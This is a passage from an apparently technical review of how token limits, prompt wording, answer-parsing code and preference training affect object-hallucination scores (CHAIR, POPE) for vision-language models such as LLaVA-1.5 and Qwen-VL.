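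Their baseline has the components and training data of LLaVA-1.5-7B. On 500 COCO images it scored as follows:

| Decoding | Limit | CHAIR_S | CHAIR_I | Recall | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 64 | 21.0 | 6.2 | 66.3 | 54.9 |
| Greedy | 512 | 46.2 | 12.9 | 80.3 | 97.2 |
| Beam search, width 5 | 64 | 18.2 | 5.8 | 64.0 | 52.7 |
| Beam search, width 5 | 512 | 49.4 | 13.9 | 79.9 | 96.1 |

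The lengths are probably in words, since 64 tokens come to roughly 55 English words. The limit is eight times higher in the second row than in the first, but the captions are only 1.8 times as long, because the model stops by itself.

The 64-token limit lowers the score, but it also lowers recall by 14 points under greedy decoding, because the short captions leave out many objects that the model would have named correctly. Which decoding method scores better also depends on the limit. Beam search has a lower CHAIR_S than greedy decoding at 64 tokens but a higher one at 512. OPERA also does better than greedy decoding at 64 tokens (17.8 versus 21.0) but not at 512 (46.8 versus 46.2).

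A limit of 64 tokens makes captions more equal in length, which is its main attraction, but not in content. *Beyond Single Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces ATED, which combines the token probabilities of several models. The paper reports its main CHAIR results at 64 tokens and puts most of its 512-token results in an appendix. LLaVA-1.5 alone, with sampling, has a CHAIR_S of 24.8 and a CHAIR_I of 8.9. Combining it with InstructBLIP greatly improves CHAIR_S, to 15.3, but worsens CHAIR_I, to 10.9.

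Fewer of the combined model's captions contain an error than LLaVA-1.5's, but a larger share of its object mentions are wrong. This may be because it names fewer objects. If every caption with a hallucination had exactly one wrong mention, the two scores would imply 2.8 mentions per caption for LLaVA-1.5 and 1.4 for the combined model. The errors could instead be concentrated in fewer captions. The main table gives neither recall nor caption length, so we can't tell from it which explanation is right.

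Even the longer limit can be too short for recent models. In Wang and Lai's tests, Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 402 tokens and Qwen3.5-9B averaged 437 under a limit of 512, so some of their captions were probably cut off.

### Methods that win at 64 tokens and lose at 512

Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) give the clearest case of a token limit changing a ranking in *REVIS*. REVIS is a training-free method that adds a vector to the model's internal state at one layer whenever that state looks poorly grounded in the image. Wu and colleagues compared it with five other training-free methods on Qwen2.5-VL-7B at three token limits. The unmodified model used greedy decoding, and the prompt was "Please describe this image in detail."

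| Method | CHAIR_S, 64 | CHAIR_S, 128 | CHAIR_S, 512 | CHAIR_I, 64 | CHAIR_I, 128 | CHAIR_I, 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 28 | 31 | 6.42 | 8.18 | 8.13 |
| VCD | 13 | 28 | 34 | 5.77 | 8.09 | 9.06 |
| M3ID | 11 | 23 | 31 | 3.94 | 6.65 | 8.88 |
| ONLY | 8 | 24 | 33 | 3.82 | 8.00 | 9.75 |
| AGLA | 10 | 23 | 32 | 3.93 | 7.22 | 9.15 |
| VTI | 9 | 24 | 35 | 3.91 | 6.35 | 7.49 |
| REVIS | 7 | 20 | 25 | 3.40 | 7.39 | 8.23 |

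At 64 tokens, all six methods have a lower CHAIR_S than the unmodified model. At 512 tokens, only REVIS does. M3ID ties with the unmodified model, and the other four do worse. ONLY falls from second place to behind the unmodified model, and VTI falls from third place to last.

Conclusions about VTI can depend on the token limit. Wu and colleagues write that VTI effectively reduces hallucinations but damages general reasoning, and they support the claim about hallucinations with the 64-token scores of 14 and 9. At 512 tokens, VTI raises CHAIR_S from 31 to 35 but has the lowest CHAIR_I, so the conclusion also depends on the metric. REVIS itself lowers CHAIR_S at 512 tokens but not CHAIR_I, which is 8.23 with the method and 8.13 without it.

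These results need a good deal of caution because they come from only 100 images. Each caption counts for one percentage point, so VCD's apparent harm at 512 tokens amounts to three captions. A score of 31% on 100 images has a margin of error of about 9 points either way, although comparisons between methods are somewhat more reliable than that because they all used the same images. The paper's main results table also gives AGLA a CHAIR_S of 29 at 512 tokens, not 32, which would put it ahead of the unmodified model. REVIS's score of 25 is the best from six intervention strengths tested, and the neighboring strengths gave 29 and 30.

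The large increase for the unmodified model is much harder to explain by chance. Under greedy decoding, the 64-token caption is the opening of the 512-token caption, so raising the limit can only add hallucinations. Fourteen of the 100 captions had a hallucination within the first 64 tokens. Another 14 had their first between tokens 64 and 128, and only three had their first after token 128.

Wu and colleagues repeated the test on two other models, and here the limit reverses the ranking of the models themselves. These are the scores without REVIS:

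| Model | CHAIR_S, 64 | CHAIR_S, 128 | CHAIR_S, 512 | CHAIR_I, 64 | CHAIR_I, 128 | CHAIR_I, 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 14 | 28 | 31 | 6.42 | 8.18 | 8.13 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 9 | 22 | 52 | 5.26 | 6.72 | 11.05 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 8 | 17 | 45 | 3.35 | 5.79 | 9.06 |

Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the smallest of the three models and tied for oldest, has the highest CHAIR_S at 64 tokens but the lowest at 512, probably because it stops sooner. In Wang and Lai's tests, it wrote 188 tokens per caption, less than half as many as Qwen3-VL-8B. The limit also affects newer models. Raising it from 64 to 512 tokens increases CHAIR_S more than fivefold for the other two, compared with a little over twofold for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

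REVIS's advantage depends on the token limit here too. On Qwen3-VL-8B, CHAIR_S is 8 with or without REVIS at 64 tokens, but at 512 tokens REVIS lowers it from 45 to 43. On Qwen2.5-VL-32B, REVIS lowers the score by one point at 64 tokens and by six at 512.

### One model, two scores: 21 and 50

Two published CHAIR_S scores for LLaVA-1.5-7B under greedy decoding differ by 29 points. Xing and colleagues report 21.0, while *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* reports 50.0.

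The settings explain most of the gap. The lower score was measured with a limit of 64 tokens and the prompt "Please describe this image in detail," and the higher one with a limit of 1,024 tokens and "Describe this image in detail." Both papers used 500 COCO validation images. Xing and colleagues also ran their model at 512 tokens, with the same prompt and images, and got 46.2, so the token limit accounts for about 25 of the 29 points.

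The remaining four points can't be assigned to any one cause. The papers sampled their images separately, and scores on two random sets of 500 can easily differ by that much. The word "please", the software and small differences between versions of the model could each have contributed. Raising the limit from 512 to 1,024 tokens probably didn't, because Wang and Lai also got 50.0 with a limit of 512.

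For this model, a CHAIR_S near 20 with greedy decoding probably comes from a short token limit, and a score near 50 from a long one. If a paper copies a score of each kind into the same table, the gap between them is larger than almost any improvement claimed for a new method.

### A limit that the model rarely reaches

Once the limit exceeds the length of nearly all captions, raising it further has little effect. An early example comes from Wang and colleagues, who built the judge model HaELM. They asked mPLUG-Owl to "Describe this image." with four different limits, and HaELM flagged the following shares of descriptions:

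| Token limit | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (%) | 33.1 | 35.7 | 35.9 | 37.0 |

Raising the limit eightfold adds only 3.9 points in total, and more than half of that increase comes from the first doubling. This is probably because most descriptions ended before 256 tokens, although Wang and colleagues don't report their lengths.

HaELM's verdicts were wrong so often that length may have mattered more for mPLUG-Owl than this small increase suggests. Wang and colleagues read some of the descriptions written under the 1,024-token limit and found that hallucinations tended to come late, after a concise passage. They recommended truncating responses, though some also had hallucinations near the beginning.

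On a yes/no benchmark such as POPE, the first word of the response usually gives the answer, so any token limit that leaves room for that word should produce the same score.

### Is later text less accurate?

CHAIR_I for LLaVA-1.5-7B roughly doubles, from 6.2% at a limit of 64 tokens to 12.9% at 512, so longer captions don't score worse only because they mention more objects. The greedy captions in the two runs start with the same text, so the text after token 64 must be less accurate than the text before it. If object mentions are spread evenly over the words, about 22% of the mentions after token 64 are hallucinated, more than three times the earlier rate.

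CHAIR_S gives a second estimate. At 64 tokens, 79% of the captions had no hallucinations, so CHAIR_S was 21%. The full captions are 1.77 times as long. If the risk per word had stayed constant, 0.79^1.77, or 66%, of them would have had no hallucinations, and CHAIR_S would have been 34% rather than the actual 46%. Very roughly half of the 25-point increase therefore comes from the captions being longer, and the rest from a higher risk of hallucination per word.

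The split differs in newer models. If the risk per token were constant, Qwen2.5-VL-7B would have a CHAIR_S of 26% at 128 tokens, provided that most captions are at least that long, and the actual figure was 28%. Its CHAIR_I rises only from 6.4% to 8.2% by 128 tokens and then stops rising. The two wordier Qwen models are more like LLaVA-1.5-7B, and their CHAIR_I is two to three times as high at 512 tokens as at 64. Later text is less accurate in most of these tests, but the size of the difference depends on the model.

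### Length or context?

Early explanations held that longer responses contain more hallucinations because errors and uncertainty build up as the model writes, and each wrong word makes another more likely. In *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025) propose that the cause is the need to give a complete and coherent answer, rather than length itself. In their account, a model that has already described what it recognizes starts to name things it can't see to complete the answer.

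They first recorded where each object appeared in a caption, dividing its position by the caption's length. In captions that LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen-VL-Chat and MiniGPT-4 wrote for 500 COCO images, hallucinated objects came later than real ones. This is consistent with both explanations, so they then tried to change where hallucinations appeared without relying on length.

One experiment used 50 images cropped to a central square with about a third of the original area and annotated afresh. The models had less to describe, and their hallucinations came earlier in the caption. Another experiment used uncropped images with a prompt that included two sentences describing the image and asked for other details. The hallucinations again came earlier. If only the number of words written mattered, neither change should have had this effect.

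In a follow-up, Zheng and colleagues added descriptive sentences to the prompt one at a time, padding each prompt to four sentences to control for length. Hallucinations appeared earlier when the prompt already described more.

They also captioned each image with five different prompts and looked for repeated hallucinations. On average, about 30% of the hallucinated objects appeared in only one of the five responses. The rest appeared in at least two, which suggests that the image and the model's associations with it determine much of what the model invents. If the errors came from random drift in a long text, they would vary more between responses.

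The experiments with cropped images and added sentences report the positions of hallucinations, not their rates, so they don't show whether hallucinations become more frequent. The sample of fifty images is also small. In the follow-up, the prompt without a descriptive sentence asks for a description of the image, while the others ask for "any other details". That wording encourages the model to go beyond the obvious, which could explain some of the shift. The comparison between one added sentence and two is cleaner because both prompts ask for other details.

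An object's position in a caption helps predict whether it is hallucinated, but the model's use of the image is a better predictor. Zheng and colleagues tested both by ranking the objects in LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions by how likely each was to be a hallucination. Ranking by position alone put a random hallucinated object above a random real one 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A measure based on attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the image contributes to the next word, reached 82%. To compute it, they replaced the EOS token with "There is also", which forced the model to name one more object after it had finished the caption. They then checked for which earlier objects the model had used the image in a similar way.

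Zheng and colleagues also built HalTrapper, a decoding method that lowers the probability of the suspected objects. With greedy decoding and a 512-token limit, it reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's CHAIR_S from 52.2 to 41.6, while mean caption length fell only from 100.8 to 100.0 and recall from 80.3 to 80.1. A caption's length therefore doesn't fix the number of hallucinations in it.

Xing and colleagues suggest a different cause, the distance between the text and the image tokens. Many language models encode word order in a way that weakens the link between tokens that are far apart, so the image tokens may have less influence on text far from them. To test this, they trained one model with the image tokens in the usual order and another with the order reversed. They then pasted objects at different places in a picture and asked each model whether the object was there. Each model did better when the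 object was in the part of the picture whose tokens were closest to the question, which was lower down for the usual order and higher up for the reversed order.

The distance between image tokens and text affects what a model recognizes, but it explains little of the rise in CHAIR_S with length. Xing and colleagues' remedy, CCA, rearranges the image tokens to bring them much closer to the text. It lowered CHAIR_S from 21.0 to 18.2 at a limit of 64 tokens and from 46.2 to 43.0 at 512, but the increase between the two limits barely changed, from 25.2 points to 24.8.

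## How much does the wording of the prompt matter?

For captions, the wording of the prompt can matter as much as the token limit. One 2023 model had CHAIR_S scores of 25% and 77% with two prompts that both asked for a short text. Most of the effect comes from caption length, but prompts that produce captions of equal length can still give different scores. Rephrasing a yes/no question seems to matter less, though the original evidence for this is weak.

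### Two requests for a short text

Li and colleagues asked five models from 2023 to caption COCO images with two prompts, "Generate a short caption of the image" and "Provide a brief description of the given image". LLaVA in this table is the original model, not LLaVA-1.5.

| Model | CHAIR_S, caption | CHAIR_S, description | CHAIR_I, caption | CHAIR_I, description | Length, caption | Length, description |
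|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl | 25.4 | 76.8 | 14.8 | 30.2 | 35.8 | 98.5 |
| LLaVA | 32.7 | 62.7 | 10.5 | 18.8 | 64.3 | 90.7 |
| MultiModal-GPT | 15.0 | 36.2 | 11.1 | 18.2 | 11.6 | 45.7 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 9.5 | 31.5 | 6.7 | 9.2 | 24.7 | 116.2 |
| InstructBLIP | 3.7 | 3.4 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 8.5 | 7.5 |

Four of the models write more when prompted for a description, and their CHAIR_S rises by a factor of 1.9 to 3.3. InstructBLIP writes about eight words either way, and its scores hardly change.

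The prompt also affects how the models rank. Li and colleagues point out that LLaVA has a lower CHAIR_I than MultiModal-GPT with the first prompt and a higher one with the second, but the gap is only 0.6 points each time, so this could be chance. The change in CHAIR_S is more convincing, since mPLUG-Owl's score is 7 points lower than LLaVA's with the first prompt and 14 points higher with the second.

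Wang and colleagues, who built the judge model HaELM, tried four prompts on three models. HaELM flagged these percentages of the responses:

| Prompt | LLaVA | MiniGPT-4 | mPLUG-Owl |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Describe this image." | 20.0 | 46.1 | 35.9 |
| "Generate a caption for this image." | 19.4 | 35.5 | 24.1 |
| "Please restore the scene in the image with words." | 18.6 | 69.7 | 47.2 |
| "What is this?" | 19.5 | 68.8 | 37.6 |

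MiniGPT-4's score nearly doubles between the best and the worst prompt, while LLaVA's barely changes. But HaELM was inaccurate on LLaVA's responses in particular. Among those that people had checked, it flagged 26% of the responses with a hallucination and 7% of those without one. At these rates, LLaVA's score would stay between 7% and 26% even if its true hallucination rate went from zero to 100%, so the small change in its score is weak evidence that LLaVA is insensitive to prompts.

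In MiniGPT-4's row, the score near 70% is higher than any prompt should give, because HaELM flagged only 58% of the model's hallucinated responses in the same check. Either the checked sample was unrepresentative or HaELM's error rate also depends on the prompt. The direction of the prompt's effect is plausible because the caption prompt produced shorter responses, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

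### Comparing models at one length

If prompts mainly change how much a model writes, researchers could compare models at a fixed length instead of with a fixed prompt. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Toward a Stable, Fair, and Comprehensive Evaluation of Object Hallucination*, propose a method for this called LeHaCE. They gave 12 models from 2023 the same 256 COCO images with 25 different prompts, using beam search with a width of 5. Each prompt i yields an average caption length ℓ_i, in words, and a hallucination rate h_i. For each model they fit a straight line through the 25 points by least squares:

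LHC(ℓ) = βℓ + α

β = Σ(ℓ_i − ℓ̄)(h_i − h̄) / Σ(ℓ_i − ℓ̄)²

α = h̄ − βℓ̄

Here ℓ̄ and h̄ are the averages over all prompts. The slope β is the number of percentage points that each extra word adds. For LLaVA's CHAIR_S, β is 0.292 and α is 8.65, so the estimate for a 40-word caption is 20.3%. These are the CHAIR_S estimates for six of the models:

| Model | 20 words | 40 words | 60 words | 80 words | Slope |
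|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 5.6 | 16.2 | 26.9 | 37.5 | 0.53 |
| Qwen-VL | 6.2 | 15.3 | 24.5 | 33.6 | 0.46 |
| Gemini-Pro-Vision | 8.0 | 12.6 | 17.2 | 21.8 | 0.23 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 9.3 | 15.7 | 22.2 | 28.6 | 0.32 |
| mPLUG-Owl | 11.2 | 23.7 | 36.3 | 48.8 | 0.63 |
| LLaVA | 14.5 | 20.3 | 26.1 | 32.0 | 0.29 |

InstructBLIP has the lowest hallucination score of all 12 models at 20 words but only the seventh lowest at 80, while LLaVA moves from eleventh lowest to fourth. A ranking at one length therefore isn't enough to determine which model hallucinates least, and Wei and colleagues recommend also reporting the slope of the score against length.

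Their data also explain why InstructBLIP looked so stable in Li and colleagues' test, where both prompts happened to produce very short captions. Across the 25 prompts, InstructBLIP's average caption length ranges from 11 to 100 words and its CHAIR_S from 1.6% to 58.2%. The length is hard to predict from the prompt. "Describe this image." produces 90 words, while "Give a thorough account of what is depicted in this image." produces 12.

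To test whether LeHaCE is more stable than averaging over prompts, Wei and colleagues drew three random, non-overlapping sets of prompts and scored each model on each set. With five prompts per set, the standard deviation of Qwen-VL's CHAIR_S across the sets was 34% of the mean with simple averaging and 5% with LeHaCE. On COCO, LeHaCE was more stable for all 12 models when each set had at least five prompts. With only three prompts per set, it could be much less stable than averaging, because three points may not determine a line well.

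Even when captions are the same length, scores still depend on the images. Wei and colleagues repeated the test on NoCaps, a collection with many objects outside COCO's categories. Gemini-Pro-Vision had the lowest CHAIR_S on COCO at 40 words, 12.6%, but ranked eighth on NoCaps, with 34.6%.

### What length leaves unexplained

Wei and colleagues conclude that prompts affect hallucination only indirectly, through response length. Their fits mostly support this conclusion. Depending on the model, length accounts for 82 to 99% of the variation in CHAIR_S between prompts and 57 to 99% of the variation in CHAIR_I.

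But the scores for individual prompts include clear exceptions. LLaMA-Adapter-v2 wrote 88 words on average for "Describe this image." and 85 for "Can you describe the scene in the image in great detail?" The first prompt led to hallucinations in 151 of the 256 captions and the second in 80, while CHAIR_I fell from 19.4% to 8.5%. The second prompt also did better on NoCaps, with a CHAIR_S of 51% against 67%. A gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance, and a three-word difference in length can't explain it.

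The second prompt isn't a safer choice in general. With it, LLaMA-Adapter-v2 scores about 18 points below its own fitted line for CHAIR_S, but InstructBLIP scores 10 points above its line. Subtracting a fixed amount for each prompt therefore wouldn't correct for wording.

Prompts that ask about objects raise hallucination scores more consistently. LLaVA wrote 31 words with a CHAIR_I of 7.0% for "Describe this image in a few words." and 33 words with a CHAIR_I of 10.8% for "Describe the objects in this image." With a similar prompt, "What objects or subjects are present in the image?", 10 of the 12 models score above their own CHAIR_S lines, and the average over all 12 is 3.9 points above. A list contains more objects per word, which raises CHAIR_S. However, CHAIR_I is also above the line for 10 models, by an average of 1.8 points over all 12, so the individual mentions are less reliable too.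 Perhaps the request makes models name doubtful objects that they would otherwise leave out.

The caption's phrasing also matters, even at a fixed length. Wei and colleagues noticed that hallucinations often follow expressions such as "in addition", "including" and "also". When they barred ten models from using these expressions, the average CHAIR_S at 60 words fell from 29.1% to 26.6%.

LeHaCE controls for none of this, because it matches captions only by word count. It doesn't measure recall, so a model could score well by writing 60 words about the mood of a scene. Some of its estimates also lie outside the range of the data. Lynx averaged at least 35 words on every prompt, yet its estimated CHAIR_I at 20 words is the second best of all 12 models.

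Papers use different prompts, but their CHAIR_S scores are roughly comparable if the prompts all ask for detail. Switching from "Describe this image in detail." to "Provide a detailed description of this image." changed CHAIR_S by 2.3 points on average over the 12 models, and by 5.5 at most. However, many methods claim improvements no larger than this average change. Adding "in detail" to "Describe this image." raised the score by 5.9 points on average, and by 17 for InstructBLIP. These figures may not carry over to recent models, which write much longer captions when asked for detail.

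### Rephrasing a yes/no question

To test whether POPE avoids this sensitivity, Li and colleagues asked the original LLaVA its questions in four wordings: "Is there a [object] in the image?", "Does the image contain a [object]?", "Have you noticed a [object] in the image?" and "Can you see a [object] in the image?" The F1 score stayed between 66.7 and 68.7, with a standard deviation of 0.78. With four caption prompts, the same model's CHAIR_I ranged from 10.5% to 18.8%, with a standard deviation of 3.22.

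This is weak evidence, because a model that always answers yes also gets an F1 of 66.7. LLaVA answered yes to 95% of the questions in POPE's random set under the standard wording, so its score had little room to fall. A model that answers yes regardless of the image will probably also do so regardless of the phrasing. InstructBLIP, which answered yes to 55% of the random questions, would have been a better test.

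Changing the task from answering questions to describing images has a far larger effect. Wang and colleagues took 100 COCO images and ten objects that models often hallucinate, and asked models about each object in the images that didn't contain it. They then had the same models describe the images and counted how often the descriptions named the absent objects.

| Model | Questions about absent objects | Answered yes | Named in the description |
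|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl | 890 | 717 (81%) | 82 (9%) |
| LLaVA | 890 | 753 (85%) | 49 (6%) |
| MiniGPT-4 | 890 | 432 (49%) | 46 (5%) |

mPLUG-Owl said yes to all 96 questions about absent books but named a book in only four of the descriptions. Wang and colleagues attribute such answers to a habit of agreeing with the user, learned in training, and conclude that yes/no questions are a poor measure of hallucination in ordinary use.

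Li and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4, whose yes ratios were more balanced. MiniGPT-4's captions mentioned only 5 of the 1,445 objects about which it answered no, and it answered yes about 961 of the 1,034 objects that its captions mentioned. InstructBLIP had no contradictions.

The two results are compatible. A model nearly always answers yes when asked whether an image contains an object it named in its caption, but most of the objects it says yes to are missing from the caption, partly because a caption names only a handful of objects. POPE can therefore detect a tendency to say yes that hardly shows in captions, and its scores can't replace CHAIR scores.

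### The text around the question

The software wraps each question in a chat template, fixed text that marks where each speaker's turn begins. In *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, Jayakumar and Thilak (2026) found with LLaVA-1.5-7B that the template can affect the score through the way the evaluation code reads the answer. After the marker that opens its turn, this model begins its answer with a space, and its vocabulary has separate tokens for "Yes" with and without a space in front.

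Some evaluation code ignores the written answer and compares the scores of one "yes" token and one "no" token. Jayakumar and Thilak tested this with the lower-case tokens without a space, which the model never produced in 9,000 questions. On the adversarial questions, this method gave an F1 of 76.1 and a yes ratio of 76%. Including the tokens the model does produce gave an F1 of 82.2 and a yes ratio of 45%. The model's answers were the same in both cases, but the first method wrongly counted 924 of its 1,644 "no" answers as "yes".

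The problem can be worse when researchers reuse the code for another model. Qwen2-VL-7B had an F1 of zero with LLaVA-1.5's token IDs, but 84.6 on the adversarial questions with token IDs from its own vocabulary.

Jayakumar and Thilak also collected the adversarial F1 scores that six papers report for unmodified LLaVA-1.5-7B. These range from 73.5 to 82.1. The cause of this spread is unknown because none of the papers states how the answers were read, and differences in decoding, prompt format or numerical precision could also have contributed.

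*Cure or Poison?* (2025) reports POPE results with the same instruction written inside the image instead of given as text. This raised Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy from 80.2% to 84.3% but lowered LLaVA-1.5's from 84.0% to 55.0%. LLaVA-1.5 answered "yes" to 99% of the questions, so it had almost stopped distinguishing present objects from absent ones.

Evaluators may also ask for a one-word answer or add a system prompt, a general instruction that comes before the conversation. Models sometimes reply without using "yes" or "no", as Li and colleagues note, so a one-word answer is easier to score. None of these studies measures the effect of either addition separately.

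Even a small effect from wording could reorder recent models on POPE. *To See or To Please* (2026) tested nine of them and found accuracies between 79.5% and 88.5%, with the F1 scores of the top six within 3 points. Wording can change scores on other benchmarks by more than that. *Promptception* (Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan, 2025) tested 61 types of prompt on ten models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, using multiple-choice questions about images and videos. Some prompts changed a model's accuracy by up to 15%, and proprietary models were more sensitive than open ones. The test measured general accuracy rather than hallucination.

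### Leading questions, caution and pressure

A question can also presuppose that an object is there. Seth, Manocha and Agarwal (2024), in *Towards a Systematic Evaluation of Hallucinations in Large-Vision Language Models*, compared direct questions with three kinds of leading request: to locate an object ("Where is the clock in the image?"), to describe its surroundings, and to imagine the scene without it. They counted a response as a "no" if it contained a word such as "not" or "none", and otherwise as a "yes". Averaged over the three kinds, accuracy on everyday objects was much lower than with direct questions:

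| Model | Direct question | Leading request |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 74.5 | 64.2 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 88.2 | 59.1 |
| Qwen2-VL | 87.3 | 69.1 |
| Llama-3.2-VL | 84.6 | 66.4 |

Part of this drop may come from the scoring. If a picture has no car and someone asks what would happen without the car, "the street would look the same" is a reasonable reply, but word matching counts it as a hallucination. Seth and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge the responses and report that its judgments generally agreed with word matching. The type of request makes a large difference too. Qwen2-VL scored 81% when asked to locate objects, not far below its score on direct questions, but 51% when asked to imagine the scene without them.

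Telling models to respond with "no" when the object isn't in the image barely changed their accuracy in tests by Seth and colleagues. Across four models and three kinds of request, accuracy fell slightly in ten of the twelve combinations and rose slightly in the other two, never changing by more than 1.3 points. Asking the models to think step by step lowered accuracy in all twelve, by 0.2 to 3.4 points. Seth and colleagues suggest that errors accumulate in the longer responses.

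On POPE, a prompt that encourages yes answers can raise LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy. The right answer is yes for half of the random questions, but the model answers yes to only 41% of them when the code parses its answers correctly. This effect of the prompt matters when judging contrastive decoding.

Two studies vary how forcefully a prompt demands an answer. *Tone Matters* (2026) sets out a test with five levels of pressure, from a neutral request to a coercive one, on Ghost-100, a benchmark in which the image lacks the information the prompt asks for. The task and decoding settings (temperature 0.7, top-p 0.9) are the same at every level. *LLM-as-Judge Framework for Evaluating Tone-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also uses Ghost-100. In that study, more forceful wording reliably increased hallucination when the models were asked for text or a time that the image didn't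 show. The study covers only open-weight models, so proprietary ones may respond differently.

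## Do the gains from preference training survive fixed decoding?

The gains mostly survive fixed decoding. When all models get the same prompt, greedy decoding and the same token limit, several preference-trained versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B still hallucinate far less than the base model. However, the best-studied versions also name fewer of the objects that are in the image. For three of them, the base model can reproduce 58 to 86% of the improvement in CHAIR_I on COCO just by ending its captions sooner.

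### What the training rewards

The usual method of preference training is direct preference optimization (DPO). Ko, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Context Blindness in DPO*, set out how its loss follows from an implicit reward for each answer y, given the image and prompt x:

r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

Here π is the answer's probability under the model in training, π_ref is its probability under a frozen reference model, usually the base model, and β is a positive constant. The reward is above zero if training has made the answer more probable and below zero if it has made it less probable. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, turns the rewards of a training pair's better answer y_w and worse answer y_l into a probability that y_w wins:

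P(y_w beats y_l) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The DPO loss is the negative logarithm of this probability:

L = −log σ(β log[π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)])

Before training, both ratios are 1, so the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of the better answer and halves that of the worse one, the loss falls to 0.41 with β = 0.5, but only to 0.56 with β = 0.2. With a smaller β, the model has to move further from the base model to reach the same loss.

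The choice of preference pairs affects what the model learns. Compagnoni, Caffagni and colleagues (2025) describe CHAIR-DPO in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization*. They sampled two answers from the model, ran an object detector on the image, and marked the answer with the lower CHAIR_I as preferred. After they dropped ties, about 70,000 pairs remained for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

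For example, a photograph might show a man, a dog, a frisbee and a backpack. Of two answers, one names all four and adds a bench that isn't there, so its CHAIR_I is 20%. The other names only the man and the dog, so its CHAIR_I is zero and it becomes the preferred answer. DPO then makes the longer answer less probable as a whole, including its correct mentions of the frisbee and the backpack.

A model can lower its loss on such pairs by recognizing objects better, which makes "bench" less probable only when the image has no bench. It can also become more cautious, which makes mentions of benches, backpacks and other easily confused objects less probable in every image. The pair rule doesn't favor recognition because it ignores coverage, so it ranks an answer with one correct object above an answer with nine correct objects and one wrong one.

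In Compagnoni and colleagues' own results, reducing hallucination also reduced coverage. Lowering β from 0.5 to 0.2 reduced the AMBER CHAIR score from 3.8 to 3.0 and Cover from 48.7 to 46.6. The base model scored 7.6 on CHAIR and 51.7 on Cover.

Replacing CHAIR with an AI judge doesn't necessarily solve this. In *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs*, Nam and Jeong (2026) ask a judge model to pick the candidate that is best grounded in the image and free of unsupported details. They don't ask it to look for completeness, though they do discourage it from rejecting an answer just for being short.

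There is some evidence that DPO can teach preferences that make little use of the image. *mDPO* (2024) gives examples in which Bunny, a vision-language model, was trained with standard DPO and then accepts a false description of the image or guesses an answer without regard to it. Ko and colleagues removed a helpful caption from the input and found that the reward gap between the preferred and rejected answers hardly changed for DPO and two of its variants. This is weaker evidence about vision, because the image stayed in the input and may have made the caption redundant.

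### Four trained models under one set of settings

Lee provides the most detailed test under fixed settings, using four public checkpoints (released sets of weights) of LLaVA-1.5-7B: RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO, CSR and HA-DPO. Every model captioned the same 500 COCO images with the prompt "Please describe this image in detail.", greedy decoding and a limit of 512 tokens. In the table, "distinct" means each object category counts once per caption.

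| Model | CHAIR_I | CHAIR_S | Hallucinated among distinct objects | Recall | Words | Distinct objects named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 14.4 | 47.2 | 26.4 | 80.5 | 89.7 | 3.2 |
| RLAIF-V | 3.4 | 14.8 | 7.4 | 68.4 | 93.4 | 2.2 |
| CHAIR-DPO | 3.9 | 14.0 | 7.3 | 65.1 | 77.6 | 2.1 |
| CSR | 5.5 | 21.0 | 11.4 | 66.0 | 75.1 | 2.2 |
| HA-DPO | 12.1 | 38.6 | 21.5 | 76.2 | 83.5 | 2.8 |

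Differences in decoding therefore can't explain these gains. The scores are also close to those published by Compagnoni and colleagues, who report a CHAIR_I of 3.6 for CHAIR-DPO at their lowest β and list 11.0 for HA-DPO.

POVID, another preference-trained version, is an exception. In Lee's tests it lowered CHAIR_I only from 14.4 to 13.7 and raised CHAIR_S from 47.2 to 58.0. On AMBER its CHAIR score was 9.8, worse than the base model's 7.5. Compagnoni and colleagues report 7.4 for POVID on the same benchmark, and Nam and Jeong report 5.4, although the base model scores between 7.5 and 7.9 in all three papers. The cause of this spread is unclear.

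Lee left POVID out of the main study because it didn't lower recall, so selection partly explains why all four remaining checkpoints have lower recall. In *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?*, Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) found a similar link between fewer hallucinations and lower recall among training-free methods, but they didn't test preference training.

### Letting the base model stop early

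A model that names fewer objects can skip the difficult ones. To separate this from better recognition, Lee compares each trained model with a base model that names equally few of the true objects. The procedure has four steps:

1. Generate the base model's captions with greedy decoding. At every token, record how far the EOS token's score lies below the highest score.
2. Choose a constant b, the EOS bias, and cut each caption at the first point where this gap is no larger than b. The result is the caption that the model would have written with b added to its EOS score at every step.
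3. Compute recall and CHAIR_I for many values of b. Together they form a curve that shows how much the base model hallucinates at each level of recall.
4. Find the value of b at which the base model's recall equals that of the trained model, and compare their CHAIR_I.

Suppose the EOS score is 6 below the top score after a caption's first sentence, 2 below after its second, highest after its third, and more than 7 below at every other point. Without a bias, the caption has three sentences. A bias of 3 ends it after the second sentence, and a bias of 7 ends it after the first.

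Lee chose b on a random half of the images and compared the models on the other half, so that b was not fitted to the images used for the comparison. Lee then swapped the halves, and repeated the whole procedure for five splits.

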